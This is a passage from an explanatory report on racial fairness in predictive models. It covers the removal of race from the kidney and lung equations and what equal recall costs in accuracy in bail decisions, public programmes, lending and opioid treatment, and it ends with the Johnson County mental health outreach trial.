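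*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. This threshold was the same for everyone, but because the formula included race, it worked like a race-specific threshold on the unadjusted estimate. If the adjustment added 15%, for example, a Black patient would not start building up waiting time until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.4.

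In 2021, kidney specialists published an equation for estimating kidney function that does not use race. The Markup's *Is the patient Black? Check this box for yes* (2025) reports that the national transplant network required the equation for new patients in 2022, and that from January 2023 transplant programmes had to review the waiting times of Black patients already on their lists. More than 21,000 people gained credit for an average of just over a year and a half of additional waiting time. The American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants* describes a study that linked the change to about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients.

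Not every eligible patient benefited from the correction. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital received waiting-time credit, 2.7 years on average. Another 104 could not receive any because the hospital did not have the laboratory records it needed.

It is clearer that the old adjustment delayed transplants than that it was inaccurate. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which the equation without race underestimated kidney function more for Black patients than for white patients. They also report that removing race narrowed the apparent racial difference in the risk of kidney failure, which they fear could draw attention away from a real disparity. An adjustment can make an estimate of kidney function more accurate and still be a poor basis for deciding who needs a transplant. The choice of equation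 depends partly on which outcome the waiting list should follow.

The lung formula had a similar effect. It set a lower normal lung capacity for Black people, so the same measured capacity looked healthier in a Black patient. An international body published equations without race in 2023, and they classified more Black patients as having severe disease. Floyd and colleagues cite a study that found the change would raise disability payments to Black veterans with lung disease by 17%. It would also double the number of Black adults disqualified from firefighting jobs. Removing the adjustment therefore helps Black people when a diagnosis brings treatment or money, but it can hurt those who lose a job because of the diagnosis.

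By November 2026, medical organisations had also removed race from widely used calculators for heart disease and for birth after a caesarean. The new heart calculator, which omits race, predicts disease at least as well as the old one. In 2025, however, researchers still counted 42 risk calculators and five laboratory tests that took account of race, and *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted even the new kidney equation unevenly.

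## How much accuracy equal recall costs

An agency that sets separate thresholds for each group gives up some accuracy, and estimates of how much vary widely. In one study, of Broward County, equalizing false positive rates appeared to raise violent crime by 7%. In another, of four public programmes, equalizing recall barely reduced accuracy. The studies tested different rules and measured the effects in different units.

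### Broward County and the four programmes

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They fitted their own model to predict violent rearrest within two years without using race, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. They then compared a single threshold with three other rules for deciding whom to detain, assuming a court held 30% of defendants, the share COMPAS had scored 5 or higher.

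| Rule | Detainees who were low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

A "low risk" detainee here is someone whom a single threshold would have released. Each one is detained in place of a higher-risk person. The rise in crime is the increase in violent crime by released defendants compared with a single threshold, which would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data, with thresholds chosen on 70% of the records and tested on the other 30%.

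This test involved a punitive use, and none of the three rules required equal recall. Rodolfa and colleagues later tested equal recall directly in four other settings.

| Programme | Places | Base rate | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose, California | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
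| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | 25% | Age relative to school year |
| Advice for teachers raising money online, United States | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

The researchers compared racial groups only in the Johnson County programme. They worked with government agencies on the first three programmes and invented the fourth so that they could publish its data.

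In each test, the researchers trained models on data from the first of three successive periods. They used the second period to choose a model and calculate how many places each group needed for equal recall. They then retrained the model and filled those places with people from the third period, whose outcomes had not been used to set the thresholds. They repeated this five to ten times for each programme.

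With a single threshold, the gaps in recall ranged from 50% higher recall for white people in Johnson County to a 250% difference in El Salvador. Separate thresholds removed most of the gap in every programme, and average precision changed by no more than one percentage point. In Johnson County, recall had been 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the period, and became nearly equal after the adjustment.

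In one early experiment, the researchers adjusted every model they had trained for Johnson County and found that precision fell by an average of only 0.06 points. Precision probably rose for some of the models. If a score is calibrated, replacing higher-risk people with lower-risk ones should find fewer cases on average, so a gain would suggest either luck or a score that had underestimated risk in the group that gained places. Some of the improvement in recall that appeared not to reduce precision may therefore have come from correcting a miscalibrated score.

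### The two costs in the same units

The Broward estimate is a percentage increase in crimes by people released, while the four-programme study reports percentage points of precision among people selected. Converting the first into the second requires one assumption.

Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants and releases the other 700. If 10% of those released commit a violent crime, that is 70 people. A 7% rise adds about five, all of whom the court would have detained under a single threshold. Precision among the 300 detainees therefore falls by about 1.6 percentage points. If the violent crime rate among those released were 20%, precision would fall by 3.3 points.

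A loss of that size is close to the two-point loss in Los Angeles and not very far from the one-point limit in the four programmes. In Johnson County, one point of precision is five of the 500 people selected. The numbers of people are similar, but five more violent crimes are much more serious than five missed offers of outreach. Whether a loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the consequences of each lost case, which precision doesn't measure.

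### Why the loss is larger in some programmes

By the earlier rule for swaps, the loss depends on how many people the agency swaps and how far apart their risks are. In the 1,000-defendant example, the agency would have to swap 42 of the 300 detainees (14%) to equalize false positive rates. Those swaps lose five cases, so the people swapped differ in risk by about 12 percentage points on average.

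How large this difference becomes depends on how many people are near the threshold. Suppose each group has *d* people at every percentage point of risk around the threshold, and the agency needs to swap *s* people. One group's threshold rises by *s*/*d* points and the other's falls by the same amount. People who lose places are on average half that distance above the old threshold, and people who gain them are half that distance below it. The average difference in risk is therefore *s*/*d* points, which gives:

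cases lost = *s*² / (100 × *d*)

| People per point of risk in each group | Cases lost with 50 swaps | Cases lost with 100 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |

Doubling the number of swaps quadruples the loss, and having ten times as many people near the threshold reduces it to a tenth. The 240-place programme was an unfavourable example because it had nobody between 40% and 60% risk, so every swap lost 0.2 expected cases. An agency can estimate its own loss in advance by counting how many people in each group score just above and just below the threshold.

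Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results. When places are scarce, the threshold is high and people who will have the outcome are common on both sides of it, so a small change in the thresholds moves enough of them to equalize recall. They expect programmes to lose more accuracy when they have more places, because the thresholds would have to move further, or when the model predicts much less well for one group than another.

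They did not test this explanation fully. When they varied the number of places in Johnson County, precision was about the same with and without the adjustment at every size they tried. The Broward result fits their prediction better, since the court selected 30% of defendants, while the programme in El Salvador selected about 3% of students. But the two studies also differ in outcomes and fairness rules, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of capacity.

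### Whether biased arrest records exaggerate the cost

The Broward estimate treats rearrest as reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that this overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a model that predicts fewer arrests among Black defendants may look less accurate when tested against arrest data but describe their offending better. The paper cites estimates that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but only 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs.

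Bias in arrest records could change the Broward result. Equalizing false positive rates there meant releasing some Black defendants and detaining white defendants with lower recorded risk. If the difference in recorded risk was about 12 points, as in the example above, and arrest records overstated the risk of those Black defendants by 12 points, the swaps would not change the expected amount of crime. If the records overstated it by more, the swaps would reduce crime. If they overstated it by less, the swaps would still increase crime, but by less than the recorded risks imply.

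The size of this bias is uncertain. Drug arrests are weak evidence about violent crime, the outcome in the Broward estimate. For violent crime, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely partly on national figures in which Black people have a higher arrest rate than white people but a lower conviction rate. This may indicate biased arrests, but weak evidence or differences in how prosecutors handle cases could also explain it.

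Their own experiment doesn't settle the question. They retrained models on the COMPAS data until Black people and others had nearly the same chance of a high-risk prediction. Accuracy fell by 31% for Black people and by 4.5% for everyone else. These figures appear to measure how well the models reproduced COMPAS's high-risk and low-risk labels, because the researchers had to use a second data set to find out who reoffended.

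On that second data set, total errors rose from 321 to 424. One kind of error fell from 90 to 3, while the other rose from 231 to 421, though the article is inconsistent about which kind is which. This lopsided change suggests that the retrained model also changed how many people it called high risk overall. The increase in errors therefore combines the effects of equalizing the groups and of selecting a different number of people. Using separate thresholds while keeping the total number of people selected fixed would avoid the second effect, and the theorem by Corbett-Davies and colleagues implies that this would lose less accuracy than other ways of equalizing selection rates.

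### Eight tests of a threshold tool

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a threshold-setting tool from Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit. Eight tests covered criminal justice, income, law school, health care, education and lending. The tool set separate thresholds to equalize either selection rates or both error rates. Narla did not test equal recall on its own.

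The tool helped most where the gap in selection rates was large. It narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of the four cases where the gap had been less than 5 points. Two of the eight tests used the same law school data, so the 14 cases are not all independent. The four cases with small gaps came from two lending data sets that compared income bands and types of business, so they give no direct evidence about race, but they are a reason to measure a gap before adjusting for it.

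The loss of accuracy varied greatly even on the same data. In one of the law school tests, the tool removed at least 96% of the gap in selection rates for all three models. Accuracy fell by 1 point for one model and by about 15 and 16 points for the other two.

Narla acknowledges that these losses also reflect a change in how thresholds were chosen. The original models used a standard threshold, while the tool chose thresholds that gave equal weight to accuracy among cases and among everyone else. This change has a large effect when cases are uncommon. On data from the lender Lending Club, one model had predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers and flagged the poorest quarter 2.8 times as often as the richest. The adjustment brought that ratio close to 1, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, although only 20% had defaulted.

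A lender using those predictions would have treated rich and poor borrowers equally by refusing many more of both. A programme with a set number of places can't do this, because the total number of people it selects stays the same. The larger losses in Narla's tests are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy such a programme would lose by equalising recall.

### Tests with a limit on places

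In most of their tests in *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) allowed a programme to select no more than 25% of people. They used a single threshold for everyone because they consider group-specific thresholds unlawful in American employment and lending.

On the COMPAS data, a single threshold set to fill the places found 41% of people who reoffended, but recall differed by 32 percentage points between Black defendants and others. A comparison method that equalized both error rates found only 24.5%, no better than choosing people at random. Singh and colleagues conclude that strict fairness rules can make a prediction worthless when places are scarce.

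This result depends on how the method achieved equality. A lottery has equal error rates because everyone has the same chance of selection, but it ignores the score. Separate thresholds can equalise recall while still using the score. In the 240-place programme, they reached 26% of cases in both groups, while a lottery among all 2,150 people would have reached about 11%.

Singh and colleagues also gave more weight to equal recall when choosing the single threshold. On the COMPAS data, the average gap in recall fell from 19.5 to 16.4 points, and recall itself fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. Their method let the threshold rise above the level that filled the available places but not fall below it. The programme therefore narrowed the gap by levelling down, helping fewer people and leaving places empty. An agency with separate thresholds could have given those places to people in the group with lower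 recall.

The limit on places usually mattered more than the weights, determining the threshold in 81% of the 9,000 combinations that Singh and colleagues tested. Raising the limit from 10% to 30% of people increased average recall from 25.5% to 52.5%. An agency may therefore find many more people in need by expanding its programme, if it can, than by adjusting a single threshold.

### What equal recall costs a lender

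A lender can equalise recall by making more loans, but this reduces its profits and harms borrowers who default. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) estimated the cost of equal recall from American credit records for 2000 to 2021. The records do not include race, so the study compared people in lower-income neighbourhoods, where the median income was less than 80% of the surrounding area's, with people elsewhere.

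A case here is someone who would not fall 90 days behind on any account over two years. In the most recent data used to set thresholds, a single threshold approved 85% of these people in lower-income neighbourhoods and 91% elsewhere. The researchers lowered the threshold only for lower-income neighbourhoods until the two rates matched, then tested the result on later records.

Closing the gap reduced simulated profit by about 0.6%, assuming a lender needs four good loans to make up for one default. The effects on people in lower-income neighbourhoods were much larger.

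| Share of people in lower-income neighbourhoods | One threshold | Equal recall |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| Approved and would default | 2.3% | 4.1% |

The 0.6% profit estimate is hard to reconcile with these shares. For every 100 people, the lender gains 9.6 good loans and 1.8 defaults. If four good loans offset one default, that would be a small profit. The estimate is therefore best treated as rough, although the effect on the lender appears small by either set of numbers.

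Some borrowers would also be worse off. The share of people in these neighbourhoods who would get a loan and default nearly doubled. As the Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* explains, default can lead to debt collection and court action, and it makes later borrowing harder. Approval benefits only people who can repay, so a higher false positive rate does more harm here than it did in the Los Angeles programme.

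Hardt and colleagues found a much larger loss, about 6.5% of the maximum profit, when they equalized recall by race, although their lender broke even at roughly the same ratio of good loans to defaults. One likely reason is that the racial groups' scores were further apart, so the thresholds had to move further. The result for neighbourhood income may therefore understate what a lender would lose by equalizing recall between races.

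Meursault and colleagues also considered a lender that replaced a standard statistical model with a more accurate machine learning model while equalizing recall. The recall gap fell from seven points to zero, and simulated profit rose from just under 99% of the maximum to just under 99.5%. In the journal version of the study, *One threshold doesn't fit all*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025) conclude that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost of separate thresholds. However, a lender that adopted the better model and kept a single threshold would earn slightly more, so equalizing recall still reduces profit.

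### Small groups and thresholds that fail on new data

In Johnson County, thresholds chosen using past records kept recall for Black and white people close to equal in later periods. The results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each period's population, varied much more.

As in Los Angeles, chance could cause much of this variation. If 300 of the 500 people selected return to jail and 33 of those 300 are Hispanic, chance could easily change the Hispanic count by five or six, about a sixth, in the next period.

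Rodolfa and colleagues found that choosing a separate model for each group made the problem worse. In a small group, the model that looks best on past data may do so by chance. If so, the agency overestimates how many cases it will find per place, gives the group too few places, and ends up with lower recall than it planned. To test this, the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up between 5% and 38% of the population. Separate models did as well as a single model only when the Hispanic share was above about 20%. One model with separate thresholds was more reliable for smaller groups.

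Small groups can also make an adjustment look worse than it is. One of Narla's COMPAS test sets had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates, so the decision about one person could determine the result. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, the threshold tool narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps instead of 9.

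The remaining failure came from choosing thresholds on the same records used to train the model. The model, a random forest, had fitted those records almost perfectly, so its scores for them were much more accurate than its scores for new people. On data about school students, thresholds chosen this way widened the gap in selection rates between boys and girls from 24 to 36 percentage points. When Narla instead chose the thresholds on a quarter of the records, held back from training, the gap fell to less than 1 point. The two simpler types of model had less of this problem, and holding back records improved their results less.

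Thresholds chosen to equalise recall within a fixed number of places may need to change when the population changes. Suppose group B in the 240-place programme grows by half, with the same mix of risks, while group A stays the same. If the agency still gives B 110 places, recall in B falls from 26% to 19%. If it instead keeps selecting the same share of people at each risk level in B, recall stays at 26%, but B needs 165 places and the programme exceeds its limit by 55. To keep recall equal within the limit, the agency has to recalculate both groups' places.

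Regular checks can show when this is necessary. Narla simulated a gradual return of the original gaps and tested a monitor that adds up small departures from a 10-point limit. Of 21 adjusted models, nine triggered an alert almost immediately because the adjustment had never brought them safely within the limit. Five more triggered an alert seven or eight steps after the simulated change began. Narla chose the size of the change, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often thresholds fail in real programmes.

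## Whether race-blind methods can close the gap

An agency that uses separate thresholds must know each person's race to decide who gets a place. With a race-blind method, the agency uses race only to build and test the model, if at all, and then treats people with the same record alike. If such a method could equalize recall as well as separate thresholds do, the agency could avoid the complaint that race decided somebody's case, and perhaps some legal risk.

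### Leaving race out of the inputs

The simplest method is to remove race from the model's inputs. This often fails because the gap in recall can have other causes. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but its error rates still differed by race. Other inputs, such as neighbourhood or arrest history, may also carry much of the same information as race.

Removing race from a model can widen a gap if the same inputs indicate different risks in different racial groups. The diabetes model without race, for example, underestimated the risk of Asian patients. The gap did narrow when UTICalc's designers removed race, but they added two medical inputs at the same time.

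In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States to predict which patients would leave early, so that clinics could offer them extra help. Removing race and other sensitive attributes from the inputs barely changed overall accuracy, and the differences between groups remained.

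### Changing what the model learns

Resampling changes the records from which a model learns. An agency can duplicate or discard records until the groups are the same size, or until cases make up the same share of each group. Reweighing keeps every record but counts some more heavily than others. The weight for people in a given group with a given outcome is:

weight = (group's share of records × outcome's share of records) / share of records with both

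In Wang and colleagues' data, Black patients left early in 60% of their episodes and white patients in 53%. This formula gives a weight of 0.90 to each episode in which a Black patient left early and 1.15 to each in which a Black patient stayed. The corresponding weights for white patients are 1.02 and 0.98. The weighted rate is then 54% in both groups, so race alone no longer predicts leaving early. But if the recorded difference is real, the new scores will tend to be too low for Black patients and too high for white patients.

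A fairness penalty changes the goal of training instead. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error, while training with a penalty minimizes:

prediction error + *λ* × gap in recall

A larger *λ* puts more weight on equal recall. Some versions set a maximum gap in recall instead of a penalty. Either way, the agency needs to know the race of the people in its past records, but the finished model can make predictions without it.

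### The methods compared in four programmes

In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani tested these methods on the same four programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues had used to measure how much accuracy is lost by equalising recall. They tried six ways of resampling and one training method that allowed almost no difference in recall between groups.

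| Method | Johnson County outreach | San Jose inspections | El Salvador student support | Advice for teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the group from the inputs | Gap slightly wider | No effect | Gap narrower, some precision lost | Gap narrower |
| Resampling | Gap remained in all six versions | Gap remained in all six versions | Narrower in many versions | Narrower in many versions |
| Fairness limit in training | Slightly narrower | Slightly narrower | Wider | Slightly narrower |
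| Separate thresholds | Mostly or fully closed | Mostly or fully closed | Mostly or fully closed | Mostly or fully closed |

In Johnson County, where the comparison was by race, only separate thresholds closed the gap. The effects of resampling were also hard to predict. One version resampled the disadvantaged group's training records so that half were positive cases, but left the other group's records unchanged. It produced large gaps, sometimes favouring one group and sometimes the other, and in the programme for teachers the disadvantaged group received no places.

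The fairness limit failed partly because the training method applied it at a score of about 0.5, while a programme with few places might have to set its threshold at 0.8. Two groups can have equal recall at 0.5 and very different recall at 0.8. Lamba and colleagues therefore blame the mismatch between this method and selecting a fixed number of people, and do not conclude that training methods can never work.

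They also trained or chose a separate model for each group. This closed the gaps when they combined the models using separate thresholds. In an early test with a single threshold, it improved neither recall gaps nor accuracy, which suggests that the separate thresholds closed the gaps. Resampled or constrained models also had more equal recall when separate thresholds were added, but they were no more accurate than separate thresholds alone.

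The comparison has two weaknesses. Rodolfa and Ghani had helped develop the threshold method, and the team tested only one training method, which was not designed for a fixed number of places. Because the team tested dropping race as a separate method, some of the other models may have kept race as an input. A strictly race-blind version would have had less information to equalize recall with.

### Better results in opioid treatment

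Training methods did much better in Wang and colleagues' study, which did not limit how many patients a clinic could help. The table shows the lower-recall racial group's recall as a percentage of the other group's.

| Method | Logistic regression and two tree-based models | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 70–71% | 67% |
| Reweighing | 95–98% | 95% |
| Fairness limit in training | 95–98% | Not tested |
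| Separate thresholds | 98% to over 99% | 83% |

Separate thresholds came closest to equal recall for three of the four models, but reweighing worked better for the neural network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the neural network gave most patients scores near 0 or 1, so that moving a threshold changed few decisions.

These results do not show that a race-blind method can close the gap, because the original models used race as an input and the adjusted ones appear to have kept it. A model that uses race can learn to give Black and white patients with otherwise identical records different scores, which has much the same effect as using different thresholds.

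Before the adjustment, recall was 22 to 25 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients, so equalizing it could mean finding fewer of the Black patients who needed help. Black patients who would have stayed in treatment were also more likely to receive a mistaken warning. All three methods often narrowed gaps by raising error rates for one group, and sometimes for both.

### Tuning one common threshold

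An agency could also keep one threshold for everyone and set it where the gap is smallest. A programme that must fill a fixed number of places can't do this, because the number of places determines the threshold. If the 240-place programme could expand, lowering its threshold from 60% to 40% risk would raise recall from 40% to 80% in group A and from 12% to 62% in group B. The gap would shrink from 28 points to 18, but the programme would need 790 places.

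McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested this approach on a system that warns college advisers in Ontario about students who may not finish their programmes. They built a model like those vendors supply and assumed the college could not alter it. They then used a tool to search for the single threshold that best balanced accuracy against flagging equal shares of students from each group. The researchers had no data on race, so they compared students by age, gender and residency.

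In the table, recall is the share of students who did not finish successfully whom the system would have flagged.

| Group | Recall before tuning | Recall after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 57% | 51% |
| 25 to 35 | 38% | 33% |
| Over 35 | 33% | 29% |
| Domestic students | 56% | 50% |
| International students | 44% | 44% |

The gap between domestic and international students halved, but only because the system would have found fewer struggling domestic students. Recall fell in all three age groups, and the gap between the youngest and oldest narrowed by less than two points. McConvey and colleagues call tuning a single threshold "a weak fairness lever". Their tool did not optimize for equal recall, so a different target might have narrowed the gaps somewhat more, but it would still have moved recall in the same direction for every group.

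In the same study, the researchers set group-specific thresholds to flag about half of every group. The thresholds made the shares flagged nearly equal, but they flagged far more students than the advisers could see. A limit on the total number flagged would have prevented that excess.

### Why race-blind methods rely on proxies

In 2018, Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley argued that methods which use group membership in training but not in decisions still treat groups differently, though indirectly. A race-blind model must give two people with the same record the same score, so it can select more of one group only by raising the scores of records that are more common in that group. The most accurate model already weights each trait by how well it predicts the outcome. Changing those weights to select more of the group therefore means weighting traits partly by how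 well they indicate group membership.

One example is an employer that has always hired on years of experience. Women in the data have less experience on average, and they also have longer hair, which has nothing to do with the job. If the employer trains a model to hire men and women at similar rates without using sex as an input, the model learns to favour long hair. Some short-haired women who would have been hired on experience are passed over for long-haired men with less experience. With a separate threshold for each sex, the employer would still hire the most experienced women and the most experienced men.

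The same thing can happen in the 240-place programme. Suppose 80% of group B and 20% of group A live north of a river, and that knowing where people live does not improve the agency's risk estimates. The agency cannot use race, so it moves places from people south of the river at 60% risk to people north of it at 40% risk, choosing at random among those who qualify, until recall is equal for the two groups.

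| | Separate thresholds | Preference for the north |
|---|---|---|
| Places moved | 70 | 94 |
| Recall in both groups | 26% | 25% |
| Expected cases reached | 130 | 125 |
| People in B at 60% risk who lose a place | 0 | About 4 |
| People in A at 40% risk who gain a place | 0 | About 22 |

Preferring the north reaches fewer cases because it sometimes moves a place to the wrong group. It also takes places from people in group B at 60% risk and gives places to others in B at 40%. If everyone in B lived in the north and everyone in A in the south, the river would identify race perfectly, so the two columns would be the same and the agency would in effect be using race. A weaker proxy would require moving more places and send more of them to the wrong people, and it might not be able to equalize recall at all.

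Lipton and his co-authors conclude that openly using a different threshold for each group is better than relying on proxies. Their accuracy argument is consistent with the theorem by Corbett-Davies and colleagues on group-specific thresholds.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a similar effect in choosing among students. A race- or sex-blind method that equalizes selection rates may favour applicants in fields that have attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A rule meant to help women would then put women in machine learning at a disadvantage. The paper warns that the resulting incentives could worsen the original injustice.

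The objection is weaker when the proxy contains information about need that is missing from the agency's records. If people north of the river live far from any clinic, raising their scores could correct label bias, even though the scores would appear less accurate when tested against those records. But without outside evidence of the bias, nobody could distinguish such a correction from a disguised preference for one group.

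### Choosing the fairest of several accurate models

Models can be equally accurate overall and still select different people. An agency could train many models and, from the most accurate, choose the one with the smallest gap in recall between racial groups. It would use race to compare the models but not to apply the one it chose. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that when a system has unequal effects, an equally good but less discriminatory model almost always exists.

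In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) similarly show that, in most reasonable settings, differences in selection rates can be reduced without losing accuracy. A perfect model would be an exception, because any change to its decisions would introduce an error.

A better set of decisions can exist that the agency has no way to identify. With a single threshold, the 240-place programme reaches 144 of 500 expected cases. Some other set of 240 people would also include 144 cases, with recall of about 29% in both racial groups. To pick those people, the agency would have to know in advance which of the many people at 40% risk would turn out to be cases. With its present scores, it can expect to reach at most 130 cases while keeping recall equal.

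Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, measured this difference using data modelled on the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. They used four methods to produce many models that had nearly the same prediction error and did not use race as an input. They then simulated choosing among 1,000 patients at a time and compared, as a ratio, how many chronic illnesses the selected Black and white patients had. A ratio above 1 means Black patients had to be sicker to get a place.

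No method achieved a ratio below about 1.2. A selection made with full knowledge of patients' later illnesses could have helped just as many qualified patients with a ratio of about 0.9. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of qualified patients did not get a place under any model. Every model ranked these patients too low, perhaps because all the models were trained on the same incomplete records, so changing models cannot help them.

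Lamba and colleagues had little success with model choice either. In the programme for teachers, they could close the gap only by losing nearly half the precision. In Johnson County, recall for one racial group was still 27% higher than for the other after a large loss of precision, and in San Jose the gap did not shrink. They were choosing among models they had trained to be accurate, so a search designed to find fairer ones might have done better. Laufer and colleagues found that randomly generated alternatives sometimes reduced differences in selection rates on new data without reducing accuracy.

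Testing on new data matters because an agency that compares hundreds of models will find some with small gaps by chance. Laufer and colleagues point out that a model could memorize the right answers in one set of records and select equal shares of each group in another set, yet be useless for people outside both sets.

The method is therefore most promising when prediction is imperfect, many people near the threshold have similar risks, and the models use different information about them. Better prediction may leave fewer distinct models to choose from. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models disagree less about individual patients when greater capacity makes them more accurate.

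### Whether anyone has a claim to the first model's ranking

Choosing a fairer model means some people lose places they would have had under another model. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that helping a disadvantaged group in this way doesn't deprive anyone of something they were entitled to. People make choices when they build any model, so no model is a neutral measure of merit that existed before anyone considered race.

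This is a good reply when the models are equally accurate. Suppose one model puts Ana at 60% risk and Ben at 45%, and an equally reliable model reverses their scores. Ana may lose her place because the agency chose the second model, but she cannot show that she needed it more than Ben did. If the second model is less accurate, she has a stronger complaint, because the agency has ignored its best evidence about who needed help. Most of the gains Lamba and colleagues obtained from model choice came from choosing a less accurate model, which is the less visible trade-off that Rodolfa and colleagues had described.

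Even equally accurate models can pass over people with a claim to help. Jain and colleagues discuss the view that equally qualified people have equal claims and should have equal chances. On this view, someone who needs help but doesn't get a place has a claim to it, though no stronger than that of the person who does. A lottery would respect both claims. In one of their simulations, three-quarters of the places went to the highest scorers and the rest were assigned by lottery among the next-highest. Precision was 87%, about the same as with the models alone. A partial lottery like this gives more people a chance, but it does not specifically address the gap between racial groups.

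The reply also applies to some uses of separate thresholds. With a fine-grained score, the first people an agency swaps may differ in risk by less than the model can reliably detect, so those who lose places cannot show that they had a stronger claim. The reply does not apply to swaps between people at 60% and 40% risk if the agency has good reason to trust those estimates.

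## Whether equal recall leads to better outcomes

Recall measures the share of cases a programme selects, not the share it prevents. Equal recall gives two groups equal benefit only if the help works equally well in both. The simplest assumption that would ensure this is that help prevents the same share of cases at every level of risk.

The table applies three versions of that assumption to the 240-place programme.

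| | Works equally well | Works better at 60% risk | Works better at 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases prevented at 60% and 40% risk | 30% and 30% | 30% and 10% | 10% and 30% |
| Cases prevented with one threshold | 43 | 43 | 14 |
| Cases prevented with equal recall | 39 | 33 | 19 |
| Share of all cases prevented with equal recall, A and B | 7.8% and 7.8% | 7.8% and 5.0% | 2.6% and 5.4% |

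If help works equally well for everyone, equal recall prevents the same share of cases in both groups but about four fewer cases overall. If help works better for people at higher risk, equal recall prevents about ten fewer cases, and group B still benefits less than group A.

If the people at highest risk need more than the programme can offer, equal recall prevents more cases than a single threshold does. But the agency could prevent even more, about 29, without considering race if it held a lottery for the 240 places among all 550 people at 40% risk.

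### The Johnson County model

Johnson County, Kansas, tested the assumption in a field trial. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial and the model behind it. The county's mental health centre wanted to reach people with mental health needs before they returned to jail, and its crisis team could contact 100 more people a month.

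The county linked data from its jail, mental health centre, health department and ambulance service with arrest records from its two largest police departments. By January 2021 the linked data covered about 1.5 million people. The researchers trained the model on people released from jail in the past three years, about 27,000 at any one time. About 8,000 of them lived in the county and had a record of a mental health or substance use problem, which made them eligible for outreach. The model used race, age, past bookings and other information to predict who would be booked into jail again within a year.

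In the last year of test data, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned to jail. That was 4.8 times the rate in the whole population, but only 12% better than ranking people by their bookings in the previous year.

The four-programme study had already found that this model's recall was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and that separate thresholds could remove the gap. Among people with high scores, the model was about equally accurate for each racial group. Among people with lower scores, it was less accurate for Black people than for white and Hispanic people. Fair selection would therefore be harder if outreach worked best for people at moderate risk.

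### The field trial

The researchers suspected that people at the highest risk might have needs too severe for a phone call and a visit to make much difference. To find out, they randomly assigned each eligible person to an outreach group or a comparison group. People in the comparison group could still get the county's usual services.

Each month the crisis team received a list of 100 names from the outreach group without knowing anyone's score. Forty came from the 50 people with the highest scores, 40 from the middle fifth of the ranking and 20 from the bottom two-fifths. The researchers chose matching people from the comparison group and followed everyone for a year. They counted everyone on the list as receiving outreach, even people the team never reached, so the results measure the effect of being on the list.

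The study's text reports 3,221 people, including 1,009 in the high-risk tier, but its table of group sizes adds up to 1,523, with 276 people in the high-risk outreach group and 232 in the comparison group. The results are probably based on the table's numbers, because those would produce almost exactly the standard errors that the study reports.

The next table shows the results for the high-risk tier, with 95% ranges calculated from those standard errors.

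| Outcome within a year | Comparison group | Effect of outreach | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the centre's services | 16% | +10.8 points | +3.9 to +17.7 |
| Entered one of its programmes | 10% | +4.5 points | −1.0 to +10.0 |
| Ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points | −9.2 to +3.4 |
| Arrest in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | −13.3 to +1.3 |
| New jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | −12.5 to +5.1 |
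| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | −25.1 to +1.5 |

Outreach clearly led more people to use mental health services. The other estimates are all in the hoped-for direction, but each is compatible with no effect. For example, outreach might have prevented a quarter of the jail bookings in this tier, but it might also have prevented none.

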